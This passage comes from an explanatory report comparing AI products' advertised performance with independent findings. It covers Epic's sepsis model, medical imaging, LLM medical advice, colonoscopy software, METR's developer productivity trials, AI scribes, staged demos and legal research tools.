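No single test diagnoses sepsis, and much of the dispute was over its definition. Epic had identified cases by hospitals' billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

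An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), used billing codes and got a better result. It tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, and one of its authors worked for Epic. The AUROC was 0.73, and 44% of the patients above a threshold of 5 had a sepsis code.

That PPV is far higher than Michigan's 12%, mostly because sepsis was much more common in the Colorado data, at 18% of stays against less than 7% in Michigan. The Colorado sensitivity was 66%, and the specificity works out at about 81%. With those two figures and Michigan's base rate, Bayes' rule gives a PPV of about 20%. The remaining gap between 20% and 12% comes mainly from sensitivity, which was only 33% in Michigan, where the threshold was also slightly higher.

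Bennett and colleagues had also found that patients reached the threshold a median of seven hours after their first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay. Even so, their study, which had an Epic co-author and came two years before the Michigan one, had found that many alerts might come too late to tell doctors anything new.

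### How much the model relied on doctors' suspicions

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the timing of predictions affected the same model's measured performance across 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, and the model caught only 20% of the cases.

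A seller could truthfully report the 0.87, although it includes predictions made after the patient had developed sepsis. The lower figures matter more to a hospital that wants an early warning. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicions, so the model may have relied partly on the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to alert. This is a subtler form of the leaks in which a model is given information from after the decision.

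The Epic model's reliance on what doctors had done can explain only part of the fall in its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information of any kind is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the comparison is fair, more than half of the fall in Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest may have come from that reliance.

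Alerts often came late in Texas too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. The figure rises to 31.4% if an alert counts as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the visit, even before the alert.

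### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company had started work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. Epic replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires both a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. Hospitals could now retrain the model on their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to do so.

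*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the new version, which all four had tuned to their own data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Alerts that were correct (PPV) |
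|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. One of the four systems came in just below that range, one inside it and two above it. Epic also predicted the rate of false alarms well. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's own figure for PPV as 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, close to the 13% to 26% that the four systems found. Most alerts were still wrong, as a buyer who had read Epic's figures would have expected. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of Epic's model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England, and found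 an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a higher share of alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, while Emory could catch the same share at 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

The 60% figure leaves out people who developed sepsis in the first hour without blood count results. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model needs those results to give a reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught about 42% of all cases.

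### Why the second version scored better

The new version of the software outperformed the old one at every site. Wong and colleagues compared them on the same patients by keeping the old version running in the background. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at the same sensitivity.

But a range of 0.65 to 0.84 is higher than the 0.54 to 0.72 in the earlier studies of the old version, so the new software cannot be the only reason for the higher scores. A different definition of sepsis may be one reason, and the mix of patients is probably another. The earlier studies covered people admitted to hospital, while the newer one also included people who visited an emergency department and went home. Few people in that added group have sepsis, and most are easy to tell apart from patients who do.

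Results from Mass General Brigham suggest how large this effect can be. About 68% of the encounters there were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alerts mainly for its admitted patients.

Reported performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the CDC uses for surveillance. But at every threshold, a smaller share of alerts was correct under the Medicare definition than under Sepsis-3, because only 1.2% of encounters met the Medicare criteria, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3. A seller could therefore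 choose the definition with the highest AUROC even though it gives a hospital more false alarms per correct alert than Sepsis-3 does.

The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, it did not fall under the Sepsis-3 definition when the researchers counted only predictions made before antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, although that may partly reflect a change in which patients they were comparing.

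It is harder to say how much local tuning helped, because all four health systems had done it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an untuned copy on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct at a sensitivity of 62%. Both results are within Epic's ranges. The new design and definition may therefore explain much of the improvement without any tuning, though one health system is weak evidence for that.

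### Scoring patients or scoring alerts

All the AUROCs above for version 2 count each stay once, using the patient's highest score. But a patient who stays for two days gets 192 scores, one every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also evaluated the predictions hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct.

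They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, they had counted only the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so the results omitted earlier false alarms for the same patients. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home sooner, which left less time for false alarms.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, so a false alarm can block a correct one later in the day. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

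Other teams that scored individual predictions got better results. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 at the four health systems for sepsis within four hours, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours. Those hospitals had tuned the model. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, which may have lowered their result because the model's score benefited less from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

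The right method for a hospital depends on how it plans to use the scores. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, judging the model on whole stays is reasonable. Wong and colleagues estimate four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis on that basis. If every alert calls a nurse to the bedside to look for sepsis in the next 12 hours, their estimate is 21 to 35 alerts per case.

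An alert also has to come early enough. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model's median warning ranged from 1.9 hours before patients met that definition at Emory to 10.3 hours before in Oregon, so some correct alerts might arrive after a doctor would have wanted to act. But clinicians on real wards seem to have acted later than those in the survey. When the model was right, its alerts came a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first relevant order.

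Epic told the journalist Vaidya that the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues mostly covered its first-generation models, and that its own guidance also recommends testing and customising tools locally. The first point is fair for the sepsis studies, but hospitals have been slow to switch to the new model. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new sepsis model and more than 100 still using the old one.

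### Medical imaging

Epic's tools use health records, but many clinical AI products read scans. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared developers' results with outside results for 86 imaging algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse in the outside test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, including 21 with a drop of at least 0.10.

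Only about a quarter of the imaging algorithms lost 0.10 or more, so the gaps for Epic's first sepsis model, its end-of-life tool and its missed-appointment tool were large by comparison. The small gaps for deterioration and readmission were ordinary. The imaging algorithms are older, and the review could include only those that someone had tested elsewhere, so the percentages may not describe products on sale now. They do suggest that a buyer who has only a developer's internal score should expect a somewhat lower score at their own site.

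### What buyers are able to see

Official clearance does not guarantee that an outside test of a device has been published. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found none for 226 (43%). Some of those companies may have given the FDA data that they never published, but hospitals can't check unpublished data. The share is similar to the 34% of European-certified radiology products that had no peer-reviewed papers.

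Epic's own figures are not fully public either, since they appear in documents that only people at customer institutions can open. For version 2 of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues give a range of 0.83 to 0.86, citing a video call with two Epic employees, while Dutta and colleagues give 0.84 to 0.88, citing Epic's customer document. The difference is small, but an outsider can't easily find out which tests produced each range.

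From January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 required companies that supply predictive tools with certified health record software to show users a standard list of facts about each tool. The list included how the tool performed on data from the developer's own sources and on data from elsewhere. The rule did not require outside testing, and a company that had no outside test could mark that entry as unavailable. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement, so a hospital that wants these figures would be safer requiring them in its contract.

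## Does an accurate system help the people who use it?

A sepsis model can rank patients well and still help nobody if nurses ignore the alerts or doctors have already started treatment. To learn whether people do better with a system, researchers have to test both the software alone and people using it. Some have done both, and the results have sometimes differed greatly.

### Medical advice for the public

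*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

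The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
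|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well at deciding how to respond, and better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people who used a model, which implies that at most just under half of them succeeded. Even working alone, the models were much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Urgency is what a sick person most needs to know, so the models' 94.9% score for naming conditions was already a poor guide to their usefulness.

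In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, 26 percentage points below their score when tested alone. People then left the condition out of their final answers often enough to lower the rate by at least another 34 points.

Incomplete descriptions caused part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

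The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Testing the models on exam questions would not have given much warning of these problems. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so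 it skips both of the steps where people and models went wrong.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied too little, choosing the best response either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success in it.

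The participants were not ill, and a frightened patient might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did. The models also date from 2024, and today's are much more capable. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models, so the 34.5% is a poor forecast for a current assistant.

A better assistant could reduce the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether widely used assistants ask the key questions before giving advice. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which a doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A good interview could therefore help a great deal. But the paper tests the assistants' behaviour, not whether people would then act on the right suggestion.

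Medical training does not reliably solve that problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than either group. In another, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but they miss about a quarter of them. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Each extra percentage point in this rate is associated with about 3% fewer cancers appearing between examinations,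 according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026).

The software can point out adenomas that doctors overlook. In some trials, each patient is examined twice in a row, so that the second examination finds what the first missed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these trials. In one, the software cut the share of missed adenomas from 40% to 14%.

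Trials that compare detection rates in separate groups of patients have had much more mixed results.

| Setting | With AI | Without AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trial with expert doctors, Italy | 54.8% | 40.4% | +14.4 |
| First published trial | 29.1% | 20.3% | +8.8 |
| Community clinics, US | 42.5% | 34.4% | +8.1 |
| One non-university centre, over 2,000 patients | 37.5% | 33.7% | +3.8 |
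| Five private practices, Germany | 34.5% | 32.9% | +1.6 |
| Seven hospitals, Europe and Canada | 38.4% | 37.7% | +0.7 |
| Community practice, US, with a different product | 35.9% | 37.2% | −1.3 |
| One community centre, Japan | 50.7% | 54.5% | −3.8 |

The European and Canadian result comes from 497 examinations that Maas, Rath and colleagues analysed in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024). They cite a review of 21 earlier trials, with more than 18,000 patients, that found an average gain of 8.1 points. A hospital that bought the software because of that average might have got a much smaller benefit, or none.

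Chance is one possible reason. Maas and colleagues expected a gain of nine points when they planned their trial, and only one other trial had come out by then. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) also planned for a gain of about nine points in their German trial of 914 patients, reported in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. Both trials were too small to detect a modest effect. Combining their results gives a gain of 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.7 to +6.3. A benefit of 8.1 points therefore looks unlikely in those clinics, but one of three or four points is quite possible.

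The doctors in both trials were also very experienced, so the software may have had little to add. Altal and colleagues combined five trials with 3,158 patients in which the doctors were trainees or relatively inexperienced, and found a gain of 6.9 points. Lux and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Germany, with a gain of 5.9 points for doctors who, without AI, found adenomas in fewer than 25% of patients and 0.9 points for the others, although these groups were too small for the difference to mean much. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the Italian trial were experts too and had the largest gain.

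The figures also give only weak support to the suggestion that a high detection rate leaves less room for improvement. The Italian doctors started from 40.4%, higher than the 37.7% in the trial by Maas and colleagues.

Doctors may also look harder when they know researchers are testing a new device, and most of the trials could not hide from them whether the software was on. Maas and colleagues suggest that their study, which ran for nearly two years, came closer to ordinary practice because doctors felt less closely watched. A Chinese trial used a sham system so that doctors would not know which one they had, and the real software still raised detection from 28% to 34%. Extra effort might therefore explain part of the early gains, but probably not all of them.

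The detection rate also shows little about which adenomas the software helps to find. In the German trial, 74% of the adenomas in the AI group were smaller than 6 mm, compared with 61% in the other group. Neither Altal and colleagues nor the review of 21 trials found a gain for advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer. Maas and colleagues found more sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth, with AI (0.30 per examination against 0.19), while Lux and colleagues found slightly fewer.

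### Experienced software developers

Before a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers and outside experts forecast how much time the tools would save. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

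For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average forecasts and the result work out as follows.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result is 102 to 139 minutes. Everyone was wrong about the direction of the effect, and the developers were still wrong about it after doing the work.

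The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, but not of how using AI would affect completion times. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about the tools, so they may have used them when working alone would have been faster. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large, with more than a million lines of code on average. The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how the projects worked. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

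In preliminary tests on the same kind of work, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checked only the core function would have counted many of these attempts as successes.

Other studies had given good reason to expect a speed-up. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do a set task with or without AI, and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. This is compatible with Becker and colleagues' result, because a set task gives a developer less chance to benefit from years of knowledge about a project. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on small or unfamiliar projects. It was a mistake to assume that a gain on one kind of work would carry over to another.

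### Measuring the effect again in 2026

The tools have improved a great deal since the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI now appeared to cut their task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

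METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

A study can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that suit AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer leaves four of the five tasks that suit AI out of the study, AI saves only about 8% on the remaining six.

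The first trial probably had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also warns against citing the result even a few months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

Developers also can't easily say how long one task took, because they now run several agents at once and do other work while they wait. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data provide only very weak evidence of how much.

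Asking people directly gives much larger estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, perhaps because AI encourages people to do quick tasks that matter less. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

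A study can stop participants from choosing their own tasks by giving them all the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This suggests that better models help people work faster, but the pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how using either differs from working without AI.

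Faster coding may not lead to as much finished software as a company expects. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than output did. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

### Systems that did help

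MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, produced one of the strongest results in favour of a medical AI system. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

In a trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance,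 but it met the trial's criterion for showing that the new method was no worse. It is still unknown whether screening with AI prevents deaths.

In the randomised trial at Penda Health, AI Consult improved treatment plans but did not measurably improve patients' recovery. Penda's earlier study of 39,849 visits suggests that even the improvement in treatment plans took some work. When the clinic introduced the tool, 35% to 40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert still unresolved. Penda then had colleagues coach one another and tracked how each clinician responded to the alerts. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. A two-week pilot at the start would have underestimated the tool's effect.

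AI scribes record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Microsoft has advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saves five minutes per visit, a figure based on a survey of users. UCLA Health tested DAX Copilot and a rival product, Nabla, in a randomised trial with 238 doctors over two months in late 2024. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than doctors with no scribe. Those with DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which was not clearly different from zero.

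The claim covers only visits where doctors used DAX Copilot, while the trial averaged over all visits, and doctors used the tool in only about a third of them. This difference does not fully explain why the trial found a smaller saving. The largest saving within the trial's confidence interval is 9.4%, or about 28% of the writing time in the visits where doctors used the tool. For that to equal the claimed five minutes, a note would have to take 18 minutes to write, which is very long for an ordinary outpatient visit.

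A system may also make work less tiring. In a randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians reported less exhaustion after they started using an AI scribe. They knew they were using it, which may have influenced their answers, but relief from a tiresome task could be worth paying for even if the scribe saves little time.

### What separates the two groups

No trial has changed the features of these systems one at a time, so any explanation of why some helped more than others is partly a guess. One difference is how they got their information. The software in MASAI received the mammogram directly, AI Consult read notes that the clinical officer was already writing, and the scribes recorded the visit. Bean and colleagues' participants had to describe the problem themselves, without knowing which symptoms mattered. The developers in METR's study knew far more about their projects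 than they could easily explain to a model.

Colonoscopy software also gets its input automatically, but the video shows only the parts of the bowel that the doctor points the camera at. The software can't mark an adenoma hidden behind a fold, so its benefit still depends on how carefully the doctor looks.

The benefit also depends on how much work the output creates. In MASAI, most of the reduction in work came from a rule that sent fewer mammograms to a second reader, so it did not depend on radiologists accepting the software's advice. The developers, by contrast, had to read, correct or throw away each suggestion, and in Chen and Stratton's firms some of that work passed to colleagues. A system that is right 90% of the time can still slow its users down if checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing one.

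People with less experience of a task may benefit more from help, as the results for less experienced colonoscopists suggest. The results for Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of training, and for METR's experts working on their own projects also fit this pattern. The radiologists in MASAI do not fit it, because they were specialists, but the software mainly changed how many of them read each image.

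Some of the difference also comes from what the researchers chose to measure. The early colonoscopy trials, for example, found more adenomas, many of them small, but did not follow patients long enough to show whether fewer of them got cancer.

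## What happened when public demonstrations and marketing claims were checked?

Sellers choose what to show in a demonstration, so it can mislead even if every statement in it is true. The presenter can pick a task that suits the system, show only the best of many attempts, edit out delays, or leave out the help a person gave. Three well-known AI videos, from Tesla, Google and Cognition, illustrate these methods.

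### Tesla's self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Its opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023). He said drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park itself. He also said the video did not show what Autopilot could do in cars on sale at the time.

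The opening text may have been true of the journey in the film, but viewers could not tell how often the car could repeat it. If a car completes a route without help on 20% of attempts, a team that films ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean run (1 − 0.8^10). The film of that run could look the same as a film of a car that never fails. The route had also been mapped in advance, and success on a mapped route is weak evidence of how the car would perform on unmapped roads.

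Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Elluswamy testified that the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. The Drive's *Elon Musk personally oversaw staged Tesla Autopilot video* points out that the video's opening text nevertheless described Autopilot in the present tense.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond in real time to a live camera and a person's voice. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes a note in the YouTube description: "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity." The note did not mention that the model never received live video or speech. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Android Authority, said the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the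 footage, and prompting via text". Google dubbed in the voice afterwards.

So someone had chosen the frames the model saw and typed the questions. In live use, the model would have to pick out the important moments itself and answer quickly enough to hold a conversation. The video did not show whether it could do either.

Google's defence was partly right. In *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023), Hsiao calls the video "completely real", apart from the shortened parts. Google had published a blog post explaining the method on the same day, and Oriol Vinyals, who co-led work on Gemini, then posted a second video of how the model actually worked. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) concludes that Gemini did have the underlying abilities. A viewer of the first video would have been right to predict that Gemini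 could interpret pictures, but the video gave no real evidence that people could talk to it about what their camera was showing.

### Cognition's Devin video

Cognition, an American start-up, launched a programming agent called Devin in March 2024. Its publicity included a video of Devin apparently completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Carl Brown, a software developer, then did the same job by hand. According to his account in ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, the job took him 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

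Even a flawless video would have covered only one job, which Cognition had chosen. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report giving Devin 20 tasks from their own work at Answer.AI, which regularly tries out AI tools for developers. Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at three, and the other three results were inconclusive. It succeeded at the first two tasks, so stopping there would have given it a perfect record. It failed at some later tasks that looked similar to those two, and the team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

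Cognition had also published a less flattering figure, saying that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench. Answer.AI's success rate was 15% (3 of 20 tasks). *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024), by another user, reported one full and one partial success in ten tasks. Counting only full successes, Devin completed 4 of 30 tasks across the two trials, or 13%. The close match with Cognition's figure is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 30 runs from about 4% to 31%, and both the tasks and the product differed from those in Cognition's test. But a buyer who relied on the benchmark would have correctly expected Devin to fail most tasks.

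Cognition's later publicity focuses on Devin's improvement. Its *Devin annual performance review 2025* reports that the share of Devin's code changes that users accepted had doubled. By April 2025, tuliren (2025) considered the $500 monthly fee a good investment, although Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*).

### Advertised figures and later findings

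A specific claim should be easier to check than a video because someone else can measure the same thing, but later measurements are often of something different.

| Product | Advertised claim | Later finding or allegation | Same quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, legal research | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | 17% of responses had a false statement or a citation that did not support the point | No. The claim covers only whether linked documents are real |
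| Workado, AI-text detector | 98.3% accuracy | At best 74.5% on non-academic text | Same measure, different kind of text |
| Evolv, weapons scanner | Detects all weapons | Missed a seven-inch knife | Yes |
| ShotSpotter, gunshot detector | 97% accuracy | Police confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts as shootings | No. The 97% treats an alert as correct unless police report an error |
| Pieces, clinical summaries | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate", according to Texas | Unclear. Texas announced no rate of its own |

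### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell tools that find relevant legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive said this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the companies' claims with 202 legal questions in spring 2024 and reported the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions in advance so that they could not later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

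Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the test questions and Thomson Reuters' main tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, on 33%. Both hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database, so the companies were right that their method reduced hallucinations. But Thomson Reuters was far off about how many remained.

LexisNexis's claim that its linked citations are "hallucination-free" is true only in a narrow sense. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation meets the company's standard because it links to a real document, but the answer would badly mislead a lawyer who trusted it. LexisNexis later wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The researchers also cite a report that the tool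 sometimes failed even this narrower test by citing cases dated in the future.

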